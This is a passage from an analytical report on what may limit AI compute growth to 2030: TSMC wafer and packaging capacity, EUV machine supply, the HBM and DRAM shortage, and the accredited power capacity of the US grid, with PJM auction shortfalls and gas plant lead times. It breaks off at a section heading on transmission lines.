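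The first Arizona factory already makes four-nanometre chips. TSMC has finished constructing the second and is installing its machines. The third could start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). In July TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, to pay for advanced packaging and for factories that will make chips using N2 and newer processes. Wei thought this would mean at least four more factories but gave no dates, saying the schedule would depend on the market. A forecast of chip output to 2030 should include little output from the added $100 billion until TSMC sets dates.

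TSMC is also considering Texas, and it is negotiating with Terafab, the chip-factory project of Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, about using capacity there. Wei insists that TSMC run any shared factory. In ordinary times, it makes little difference to American data centres whether a wafer comes from Arizona or Tainan, so these factories would ease the shortage only by adding to world output.

### When supply might meet demand

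The date when TSMC is expected to meet demand has moved later during 2026. CNAS took Wei's remarks in April to mean that this would not happen until 2027. In July an analyst asked whether TSMC would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei gave no guarantee either way, but he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

By October, TSMC no longer gave a date for supply to catch up with demand. 박 reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 reports that on the same call, Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

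The size of the gap is just as uncertain. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced processes was about three times what TSMC could make. In July 2026, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for N3 and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei would say only that the gap was "very big". The analyst's figure may be closer to what customers would buy, since the threefold figure could include inflated requests that Wei says he discounts.

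TSMC's planning also bears on whether power is scarcer than chips. Wei said in July that the company checks the location, construction and racks of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. By October it had sent a team to the United States to examine power supply and data-centre construction, and said that demand still exceeded supply after accounting for these limits. This claim is more informative than a count of orders, because a customer without a powered site can still place an order. But TSMC has not published the assessment, and it made the claim on a day when Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending.

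### Advanced packaging is tight again

TSMC has greatly expanded its packaging capacity since 2023, when packaging was the bottleneck, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called its CoWoS packaging "tight but easing". TSMC had also sent some CoWoS work to outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia had used Amkor for H200 GPUs bound for China. Intel offered an alternative, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges. Google and Amazon were adopting it for some versions of the TPU and Trainium.

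In July, Wei described a worse situation, saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed competition from EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's technology, because Intel's packaging would let TSMC sell more wafers. Some customers must therefore have been short of packaging rather than wafers, even though the N3 factories were full. This is possible because phone chips do not need CoWoS and can use the wafer capacity that AI customers lack the packaging to use.

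Google may be one of those customers. CNAS cites reports that a lack of CoWoS capacity led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Equipment for testing finished chips was also in short supply in July.

TSMC gave no sign on its October call that the shortage had ended. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, said demand for CoWoS remained strong and the company would make sure customers had enough, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Packaging, testing, mask making and a few smaller items together account for 10% to 20% of TSMC's 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion. Wei said the company moves money to whichever machines are the bottleneck, sometimes in the wafer factories and sometimes in packaging.

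Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of about 4,700 square millimetres, 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and 周 reports that more than 98% of them work. For 2028, TSMC plans packages 14 times the exposure area, with room for up to 20 stacks of HBM. Each will do more computing than a current accelerator but will also take up more packaging capacity, so the number of packages will understate how much TSMC has to expand.

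### How many chips EUV machines could print by 2030

Cleanrooms and packaging plants can grow within a few years if TSMC pays for them. Patel argues that the limit will then shift to EUV machines, by 2028 or 2029, because ASML is their only maker and cannot expand quickly. He uses this to estimate the most AI compute that the world's factories could produce in 2030, starting from what one gigawatt of Rubin requires:

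| Premise | Patel's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers per gigawatt | 55,000 | |
| EUV exposures per N3 wafer | 20 | 1.1 million exposures |
| Exposures for the five-nanometre and memory wafers | about 0.9 million | about 2 million per gigawatt |
| Speed of one machine | 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | about 590,000 exposures a year |
| Machines needed for one gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5 |
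| Machines in use by 2030 | about 700 | 200 gigawatts a year |

Most of the 700 machines do not exist yet. Patel counts 250 to 300 in use in early 2026. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. If production rises steadily, ASML will make about 435 machines from 2026 through 2030, bringing the total to between 685 and 735.

The 200 gigawatts is a ceiling because it assumes that every machine works for AI. Patel says himself that this will not happen, since phones, PCs and other products need EUV too. Machines delivered during 2030 will also contribute little that year, as installation takes months. Without them there would be about 600 machines. The estimate is also sensitive to speed, so the last column below assumes that the average machine exposes 100 wafers an hour instead of 75:

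| Share of machines serving AI | 700 machines (Patel's assumption) | 600 machines | 700 faster machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 GW a year | 171 GW | 267 GW |
| Half | 100 GW | 86 GW | 133 GW |
| A quarter | 50 GW | 43 GW | 67 GW |

AI probably uses about a quarter of the machines now. Patel estimates that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts of compute in 2026, which would occupy about 70 machines, or roughly a quarter of those in use. This estimate of AI's share is rough because some of those chips were made in 2025, many are Blackwells rather than Rubins, and other countries are adding compute too. If it is about right, reaching 100 gigawatts a year by 2030 would require AI's share to double while the number of machines more than doubles.

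Even 50 gigawatts a year is more than the 30 gigawatts that all AI chips sold through 2025 would draw, but AI companies want more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Patel calls this reasonable because it is about a quarter of 200 gigawatts. If only half the machines served AI, OpenAI would need about half of all AI chips, and if only a quarter did, it would need slightly more than all of them.

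Patel's ceiling could be too low. For simplicity, he leaves out improvements in machine speed, although he says that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 watts to 1,000 and that its machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models. But older machines will still make up a large part of the fleet in 2030, and owners can upgrade them only partly. Wafers may also need fewer exposures than he assumes. The version of N3 that Google uses has far fewer EUV layers than TSMC's first version. With 15 exposures per N3 wafer instead of 20, the ceiling would rise to about 230 gigawatts.

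Patel's interviewer suggested another way around the limit, which is to make AI chips on older seven-nanometre lines. These lines can print their patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing each layer several times, and the interviewer thought using them might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel accepts that companies might do this if compute became valuable enough, but he thinks the chips would perform far worse than their specifications imply. He says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation when both run the same large models at a high speed, although its rated advantage is only two or three times.

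That comparison supports his point less than it seems to, because he also says the two generations use the same manufacturing process. The difference comes from design and the links between chips, and a new seven-nanometre chip could copy some of that. A more serious drawback is that chips from an older process do less work per watt, so using them to avoid a shortage of EUV machines would increase the demand for electricity.

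ASML could also make more machines than Patel expects. He argues that it cannot expand quickly because it depends on a few highly specialised suppliers. Each machine contains about 18 mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML would also need more light sources, made in San Diego, and more of the stages that move the wafer and the mask at high speed.

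ASML and its suppliers have a strong financial reason to expand production. The 3.5 machines needed to support a gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and the machines keep working for years. Patel attributes the slow expansion partly to suppliers who do not believe forecasts of 200 gigawatts a year. His figure of just over 100 machines therefore depends partly on how confident he expects suppliers to be, and their confidence can change faster than their factories can.

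ASML seems to have started expanding its output. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said that ASML had announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028 the day before. He gave no number, so it is unclear whether the expansion goes beyond what Patel assumed in March. An extra 20 machines a year from 2028 to 2030 would add 60 machines to the fleet and raise the ceiling by about 17 gigawatts, or by less than 9 if AI used half of the new machines. Even a large increase in ASML's output starting in 2028 would therefore have a limited effect by 2030.

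ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA, will not help TSMC much in this period either, because Wei plans to start using them only in 2030, when he expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. TSMC's Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks for the company's expansion because it plans with its suppliers well in advance, but in October TSMC said that chipmaking equipment was still in tight supply.

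## Memory as a separate limit on chip output

A shortage of HBM, the stacked memory beside each logic die, can limit accelerator output even when TSMC has spare wafer capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Each extra stack of HBM therefore leaves less memory for everything else, including the servers that hold the AI chips.

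### Why running models takes so much bandwidth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a record of the text so far, called the KV cache. If memory delivers these too slowly, the logic die sits idle. The cache grows with the length of the text, so models that reason at length before they answer need more memory. Patel says SemiAnalysis argued in 2024 that this would strain supply, but memory prices took about a year to reflect it.

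HBM is fast because its connection to the logic die is very wide. A stack of HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DDR5 memory attached along the same length of chip edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. Designers can't make up the difference by adding more DDR5, because a die has a maximum size and its edges also have to carry the links to other chips.

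Patel's interviewer asked whether AI companies could use ordinary DRAM for work that isn't urgent, since it yields about four times as many bits per wafer. Patel replied that the logic dies would spend most of their time waiting for data, and that customers don't want slow models. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed on its existing chips. It is surprising that a company short of compute doesn't offer this, so either customers value speed very highly or the saving is smaller than Patel thinks.

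### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and rise further with its successor, HBM4E. Samsung said on its October earnings call that this is because the dies in HBM4E and HBM5 are larger and need many more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*).

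Newer accelerators also carry more HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more than the first Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD is increasing HBM by 50% from its MI350 to its MI400, and Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of eight DRAM dies to stacks of twelve. If the supply of HBM stayed constant, a 50% increase per chip would reduce the number of chips that could be made by a third.

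The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, that 9% uses about 22% of the wafer area. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* repeats a Samsung executive's figure of 20% of DRAM production for 2026, which fits this estimate if he was counting wafers rather than bits. He expected nearly 30% in 2027. At four times the area per bit, the same 9% would use 28%, so the change from three to four times could account for most of the increase even if HBM's share of bits hardly grew.

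AI servers need more ordinary DRAM too. Each processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, up from 512 in the previous generation.

### What fewer phones and PCs would free

Falling sales of phones and PCs free memory as well as logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many bits a fall in consumer shipments would free in 2026. Those are bits of ordinary DRAM, however, and the same wafers would yield only about a third as many bits of HBM. The last two columns make that conversion:

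| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM freed (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers (billion gigabits) | Share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 3% | 3.7 | about 11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 7% | 9.2 | about 27% |
| 50% | 55.4 | 14% | 18.5 | about 53% |

Chiam and colleagues note that a 25% cut would free bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Measured in wafers, the freed capacity would cover closer to a quarter of that demand, or a fifth at the HBM4 ratio.

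They consider even this optimistic, because they expect shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%. They also believe Samsung, and probably the other memory makers, had already planned production around a fall of that size, so it would free no additional memory. Demand for server memory would rise by more than consumer demand fell.

Patel expects phone sales to fall much more steeply, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. The research firm Gartner forecast a decline of only 8.4% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Even if Patel is right, the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than sales, because cheap phones with little memory would disappear first. He also says consumer devices use more than half of all memory, but the table implies they use about 28% of DRAM,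 which agrees better with Engadget's figure of roughly 70% for AI data centres.

The freed memory would be enough to match the freed logic wafers. Moving a quarter of phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would give AI about 17% more N3 wafers, and a 25% fall in consumer devices would free enough DRAM wafers for 20% to 27% more HBM. But memory makers would have to use all of those DRAM wafers for HBM, and in 2026 they had little financial reason to do so.

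### Why ordinary DRAM became as profitable as HBM

Buyers of HBM agree prices in advance, usually for a year at a time, while prices for ordinary DRAM can change much faster. According to CNAS, some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM. They predicted that customers who wanted more HBM in 2027 would have to pay much more.

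The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM at its target prices.

Even so, HBM may earn less per wafer than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The brokerage GF Securities expects ordinary DRAM to peak that year at $16 per gigabyte, or $2 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. HBM4 would then sell for 1.5 to 2.75 times as much per bit but take three to four times the wafer area, and stacking it adds further cost. This comparison combines two firms' forecasts and could be well off. If it is roughly right, memory makers give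 up revenue on each wafer they move to HBM.

The three companies are moving wafers to HBM anyway. A class action against them, described in VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027*, treats this as evidence that they colluded to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. They may instead be doing it because HBM customers are the largest buyers and commit for years, and because HBM would again be more profitable if ordinary DRAM prices fell.

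Accelerator designers can use less memory per accelerator. 聯合新聞網 reports that several are considering stacks of eight dies instead of twelve for 2027. The same number of DRAM dies would then make 50% more stacks, although TrendForce expects each gigabit to cost 10% to 20% more, because every stack needs a base die whatever its height. An accelerator with less memory probably draws nearly as much power, so the same memory supply would be enough for more gigawatts of chips.

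High memory prices also leave less money for the rest of a data centre. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage would account for 47% of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing by 50% in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything else, including logic chips, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%, from $53 to $48 for every $100 of total spending in 2026. That is hard to believe in a year of rapid expansion. Patel put memory at about 30% of spending in 2026, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of 2027 memory revenue.

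### Why the memory makers were slow to build

Demand for memory can change much faster than producers can build factories. When prices rise, every producer invests, and by the time the new factories open there is often too much memory. CNAS says these cycles reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones, which gives the remaining producers reason to be cautious about expanding.

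According to Patel, memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024 because of the latest bust, and started building again only three to six months after prices had clearly risen. He expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028 and considers the lack of buildings the main problem in 2026 and 2027. Better technology used to make up for some of the shortage, but CNAS notes that the density of memory chips has improved little in the past decade.

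Since 2025 all three companies have raised their spending sharply. Where it will produce memory, the dates mostly fall in 2028 or later:

| Company | Spending | New capacity | How long it expects shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | At least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion | HBM packaging and testing plant in Cheongju by the end of 2027; HBM plant in Indiana; twice the wafer capacity within five years | Through 2030 |
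| Samsung | 76.8 trillion won on chips of all kinds in 2026, up 62% | Fifth factory at Pyeongtaek by 2028 | Through 2028 |
| Micron | $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year | New factories in 2028, including an HBM plant in Hiroshima | Through 2028, with no end date in view |

Techzine's *SK Hynix to double wafer capacity amid AI memory shortage* reported the company's plan in June. The planned increase amounts to growth of about 15% a year. CNAS says the total bandwidth of HBM produced has grown more than fourfold each year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each generation of HBM provides more bandwidth per wafer, but most of the past growth must have come from diverting wafers from other uses. Samsung said in October that its investment would rise sharply in 2027, but too late to add much to 2028 output.

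Long contracts may make the companies bolder. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, and Samsung wants 60% to 70% of its capacity under contract by 2030. Micron has 26 such agreements, some running to 2031, backed by $32 billion in customer commitments. But The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* puts Micron's revenue in a single quarter at $54 billion, so the commitments equal less than two months of sales and would not protect the company for long in a serious downturn.

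### When the shortage might ease

Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, said in August that the shortage would last until the end of 2030, as 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reported. He repeated the 2030 forecast in October. The forecasts from outside the industry are mostly more hopeful:

- The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*.
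- TrendForce's November forecast has ordinary DRAM prices levelling off in the second half of 2027 and falling from the first quarter of 2028, or one quarter earlier if server orders weaken.
- GF Securities expects the price to halve in 2028, to $8 per gigabyte.
- Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years but is cautious about 2028, according to a headline that 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists.

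Producers benefit from talk of scarcity, but Digitec's *Trendforce* notes that the two sides are also partly describing different things, since TrendForce forecasts prices of ordinary DRAM while the producers talk about the whole market, including HBM. Memory can stay scarce even if prices stop rising. Still, Micron's claim that 2028 will be tighter than 2026 is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that prices will fall from January 2028.

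A lower price for ordinary DRAM would help AI chipmakers even if HBM remained scarce. If ordinary DRAM fell to $1 per gigabit, as GF Securities forecasts for 2028, and HBM4 stayed at its 2027 price, then at the three-to-one ratio a wafer of HBM would bring in at least as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. That would give producers a reason to move more wafers to HBM.

### Memory and the question of power

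Extra logic wafers may do little to make electricity the limit until new memory factories open. If TSMC finds more N3 capacity, Chiam and colleagues expect its customers to turn immediately to the memory makers for HBM, but those companies have already sold all or most of their 2027 output. American data centres would still be waiting for chips because of the memory shortage. Analysts who forecast a chip surplus from TSMC's expansion alone are therefore likely to expect it too early.

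Most new N3 factories and most new memory factories will reach volume production around 2028, so the two shortages could ease together, and a lack of power would be most likely to show then. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* reports a growing risk that DRAM contract prices will fall in 2028, because new factories will add supply and demand for servers may weaken. The reasons it lists for weaker demand include limits on electricity and a more cautious American policy on data centres after the November 2026 elections. Companies can build more accelerators if new supply makes memory cheaper, but a price drop caused by developers lacking the power to run more accelerators would be a sign that power had become the binding constraint.

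## How much dependable power the US grid can add

American data centres can use the chips from the factories due around 2028 only if they have electricity by then. The US grid has plenty of electricity over a whole year, but it comes close to running short for a few hours at a time on hot summer evenings and cold winter mornings, when demand peaks and some plants can't run. The number of new data centres it can supply depends mostly on how much power its plants can deliver in those hours.

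### Energy, nameplate capacity and accredited capacity

A plant's energy is the electricity it produces over a period, measured in megawatt-hours. Its nameplate capacity is the most power it can produce at any moment, and its accredited capacity is the part of that power the grid operator counts on during shortages.

A power plant can produce far less energy than its maximum over a year and still be dependable when the grid needs it. American coal plants produced only 42% of their maximum possible energy in 2023, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states, still counted on coal plants for 84% of their nameplate capacity, because a plant that stands idle in April can usually run during a cold spell in January.

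Solar farms, by contrast, can produce a lot of energy over a year but add little dependable power for their size. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. Roughly 4 gigawatts of solar farms would produce that much, since they typically average about a quarter of their nameplate output. PJM would count on those farms for only about half a gigawatt, or 13% of their nameplate output.

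### How PJM rates each kind of plant

PJM calls these percentages effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. It simulates its grid hour by hour under many years of weather, adds a plant, and works out how much more demand the grid could serve at the same risk of a shortage. If 100 megawatts of new solar farms let the grid serve 13 megawatts more demand, solar has an ELCC of 13%.

The rating applies to the next plant of its kind, so it falls as developers build more such plants. In the SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) explain that solar farms in a region produce power at about the same hours. Once there are enough of them, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening or to a winter morning before sunrise, when another solar farm would not help. In some congested parts of Texas, planners already give new solar no credit when they calculate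 how much firm capacity they need.

Batteries lose value for a similar reason. A four-hour battery can cover a shortage of up to four hours, and once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. Eight-hour batteries would then get a high rating until they had covered the eight-hour shortages too.

Gas plants don't count in full either. CSIS gives PJM's ratings as 95% for nuclear, 78% for gas and 34% for onshore wind, and explains that gas supply can fail during winter storms. Applied to a group of 278 proposed plants that PJM was studying together in early 2026, the ratings give:

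| Type of plant | Nameplate (MW) | PJM's rating | Accredited (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 11,646 | 13% | about 1,510 |
| Gas | 5,460 | 78% | about 4,260 |
| Nuclear | 1,503 | 95% | about 1,430 |
| Wind and other | 498 | 34% | about 170 |
| Total | 19,107 | 39% on average | about 7,370 |

Solar makes up more than half of the nameplate capacity in the table but adds only about as much accredited capacity as five nuclear projects that together have an eighth of its nameplate capacity. The group also includes 10.7 gigawatts of batteries and plants that combine generation with batteries, whose ratings depend heavily on how many hours the batteries can supply power. PJM revises all its percentages for each auction, so these are only a rough guide to the plants' eventual accredited capacity.

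### What the country adds each year

American nameplate capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and the time CSIS wrote, to 1,318 gigawatts, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that accredited capacity had not grown over the same period, and might have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal. In 2024, developers built a record 30 gigawatts of solar and 5 gigawatts of wind. Under PJM's percentages, those 35 gigawatts add about 5.6 gigawatts of accredited capacity.

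CSIS calls this adjustment rough because each grid operator uses its own percentages. PJM's percentages reflect a grid with serious winter risk, so they probably undervalue solar in places where the risk comes on summer afternoons.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding barely 15 gigawatts of accredited capacity a year, after subtracting plants that close, and will be adding more than 20 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. They track 40,000 generating units and use satellite images to see which new plants are far enough along to open on time. They expect less than 10 gigawatts of new gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027, and more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, measured by nameplate capacity.

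Under PJM's ratings, 10 gigawatts of gas, 20 of solar and 5 of wind would add about 12 gigawatts of accredited capacity. To reach the estimated 15 gigawatts, batteries would have to supply the other 3 and also make up for any plants that close. The estimate is therefore reasonable, but it could be several gigawatts too high or too low, depending on how grid operators rate batteries and how many coal plants stay open.

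How much dependable power the grid can add depends heavily on how many coal plants stay open. As recently as 2023, forecasters expected 70 to 100 of the country's 188 gigawatts of coal capacity to close by 2035, but utilities have since postponed many of the closures. Each gigawatt of coal that stays open provides as much accredited capacity as 1.1 gigawatts of new gas plants. Restarting closed nuclear reactors helps less, since CSIS lists only three candidates, with a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts.

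The 15 gigawatts also have to serve new factories, electric heating and everything else that raises demand. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that headroom, the accredited capacity left after peak demand and required reserves, is already close to zero nationally and will turn negative by 2027. They sell the model behind this estimate, but CSIS also wrote in 2025 that the country had effectively no spare capacity beyond regional pockets. A surplus in one region is of little use to a data centre in another without transmission lines between them.

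### The shortfall in PJM

PJM's auctions provide the best public measure of spare capacity in the region with the most data centres. Power plant owners who win an auction promise to keep their plants available for a year starting in June, and PJM pays them for this separately from the electricity they sell. PJM tries to buy enough accredited capacity that a shortage occurs on no more than one day in ten years.

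Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, sets out how PJM calculated the requirement for 2027/28. It took the forecast peak of 164,579 megawatts, added a 20% reserve, and multiplied the result by 77.2%, the average rating of all its plants. That gave 152,400 megawatts. The same calculation for the years on either side shows how quickly the headroom disappeared:

| | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|---|
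| Forecast peak demand (GW) | 159.3 | 164.6 | 166.0 |
| Target reserve | 19.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Average rating of plants | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| Accredited capacity required (GW) | 146.1 | 152.4 | 156.0 |
| Accredited capacity obtained (GW) | 146.2 | 145.9 | 149.2 |
| Headroom (GW) | +0.1 | −6.5 | −6.8 |

PJM requires less accredited capacity than its forecast peak demand because its ratings mostly reflect how plants perform in winter, when more of them fail. On summer afternoons, when demand is highest, the same plants can usually deliver more than their accredited capacity. Each extra gigawatt of forecast demand therefore raises the requirement by about 0.94 gigawatts. At that ratio, 15 gigawatts of new accredited capacity a year could serve about 16 gigawatts of new demand of all kinds.

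PJM's auction for 2026/27 cleared just 139 megawatts above the requirement, according to its *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). For 2027/28, PJM bought 134,478 megawatts and counted another 11,299 from utilities that supply their own capacity. The *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) put the shortfall against the requirement at 6,623 megawatts, which PJM later reduced to 6,517 by counting customers who cut their use when prices rise. The reserve margin was 14.4% for the auction alone and 14.9% with the self-supplying utilities included, against a target of 20%.

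PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the next auction, held in July 2026, fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement. PJM bought about 3,700 megawatts more than in the previous auction, but new plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 megawatts. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for existing plants and from fewer plants staying out of the auction. Higher ratings also raise the requirement, so they did little to close the gap. PJM serves about a fifth of the American population, but its 525 megawatts are only 3.5 percent of the 15 gigawatts that Ontiveros and colleagues expect nationally. Either other regions are adding far more or the national estimate is too high.

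The price cap that PJM agreed with its states' governors directly explains little of the shortfall. Only 810 megawatts of offers for 2027/28 were above the cap, and at most 1,277 megawatts went unsold in the following auction. A cap can discourage investment, as PJM says, but its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) notes that any new plant able to open by June 2027 had probably applied for a grid connection between 2015 and 2021. Prices in 2025 came too late to influence those decisions.

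PJM blames the shortfall mainly on data centres arriving just after its spare capacity had gone. About 54 gigawatts of plants in its region closed between 2011 and 2023, when demand was flat and they didn't need to be replaced.

A shortfall does not mean that PJM expects blackouts. The region still has a 14.7% reserve margin for 2028/29, and PJM (2026) describes the consequence as thinner reserves and more risk. The risk grows if demand keeps rising faster than supply. The state regulator, the Pennsylvania PUC, hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model the next decade. DiGangi (2026) reported that in the worst case, PJM would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its standard.

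A data centre can still open when headroom is negative. Unless a utility refuses the connection or PJM can interrupt its supply, the data centre runs and everyone in the region shares the extra risk. The accounting shortfall limits AI companies only when regulators turn it into a rule about who may connect. PJM has started to do this by proposing that large new customers accept interruptions if they don't bring their own supply.

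PJM also wants to buy new capacity in a one-time auction. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years and charge most of the cost to large customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, partly because of doubts about how PJM would divide the cost. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that the new plants would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start running. In October, PJM (2026) filed an amended plan that would open bidding on 1 March 2027. Even if the auction succeeds, some of the capacity may arrive four years after the shortfall it is meant to fill.

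### Why a new gas plant takes at least four years

Gas is the quickest way to add a lot of accredited capacity, but a gas plant that a developer starts planning now will probably not run before 2030. The main steps, some of which can overlap, are:

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Study of the grid connection | One to two years under PJM's new process |
| State and local permits | Varies widely |
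| Gas turbine | Three to four years from order |
| Transformer that raises the plant's voltage for the grid | Three to four years, and up to five for some large transformers |
| Construction | One year at the fastest |
| Whole project | At least four years, and up to six for the most efficient type |

Every new plant joins an interconnection queue, where the grid operator studies which lines and substations the plant might overload and how much the owner must pay to upgrade them. PJM used to study requests one after another, so speculative projects could delay serious ones. It now studies them in groups and prioritizes projects that are ready to build. A FERC official said in October that the best case is now 375 days and the worst about two years or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). In June, FERC also approved a faster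 track in PJM, with studies of about ten months for up to ten state-sponsored projects.

Projects that finish the study may still not be built. About 57 gigawatts of projects in PJM have completed their studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement. Since 2020, developers have cancelled signed agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas plants. PJM tracks why projects miss their construction milestones, and Ontiveros and colleagues report that permits caused 29% of milestone changes between January 2023 and January 2026, while supply chains caused 23%.

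PJM has an interest in this explanation because critics had long called its queue the main obstacle to new plants. The 57 gigawatts support PJM's view that approval is no longer the main problem. But its critics also have a case, because plants had to apply between 2015 and 2021 to be ready by 2027, and a faster queue in those years would have let some of them open earlier.

Estimates of equipment lead times differ. Ontiveros and colleagues say turbines and transformers both take three to four years, up from about 18 months. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting, reports that high-power transformers took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and now take as long as five years. The two accounts have different baselines and probably cover different mixes of transformers, but by both accounts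 waits have roughly doubled. The International Energy Agency also found that waits for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Three to four years is the better figure for planning a typical plant, though the slowest orders may take five.

A developer who orders a turbine at the end of 2026 would therefore receive it between late 2029 and late 2030, and would still have to finish the plant. CSIS similarly warned in 2025 that a new order was unlikely to produce power before 2030. The owners of most gas plants that will open in 2028 and 2029 have already ordered their equipment.

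EIA data cited by CSIS showed nearly 30 gigawatts of new gas plants due by 2030, while a broader S&P survey found plans for more than 70. How much of the difference gets built depends on how many turbines manufacturers can deliver. The industry added over 220 gigawatts between 2001 and 2005, but turbine makers could fill more orders then, and they are now wary of expanding for a boom that may end.

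Patel estimates that a gas plant connected to the grid now takes longer to build than a chip factory. His argument that power can expand faster than chip production therefore relies on smaller generators at the data centre, which developers can buy from other manufacturers and install without waiting for a grid connection.

### Transmission lines take longer still

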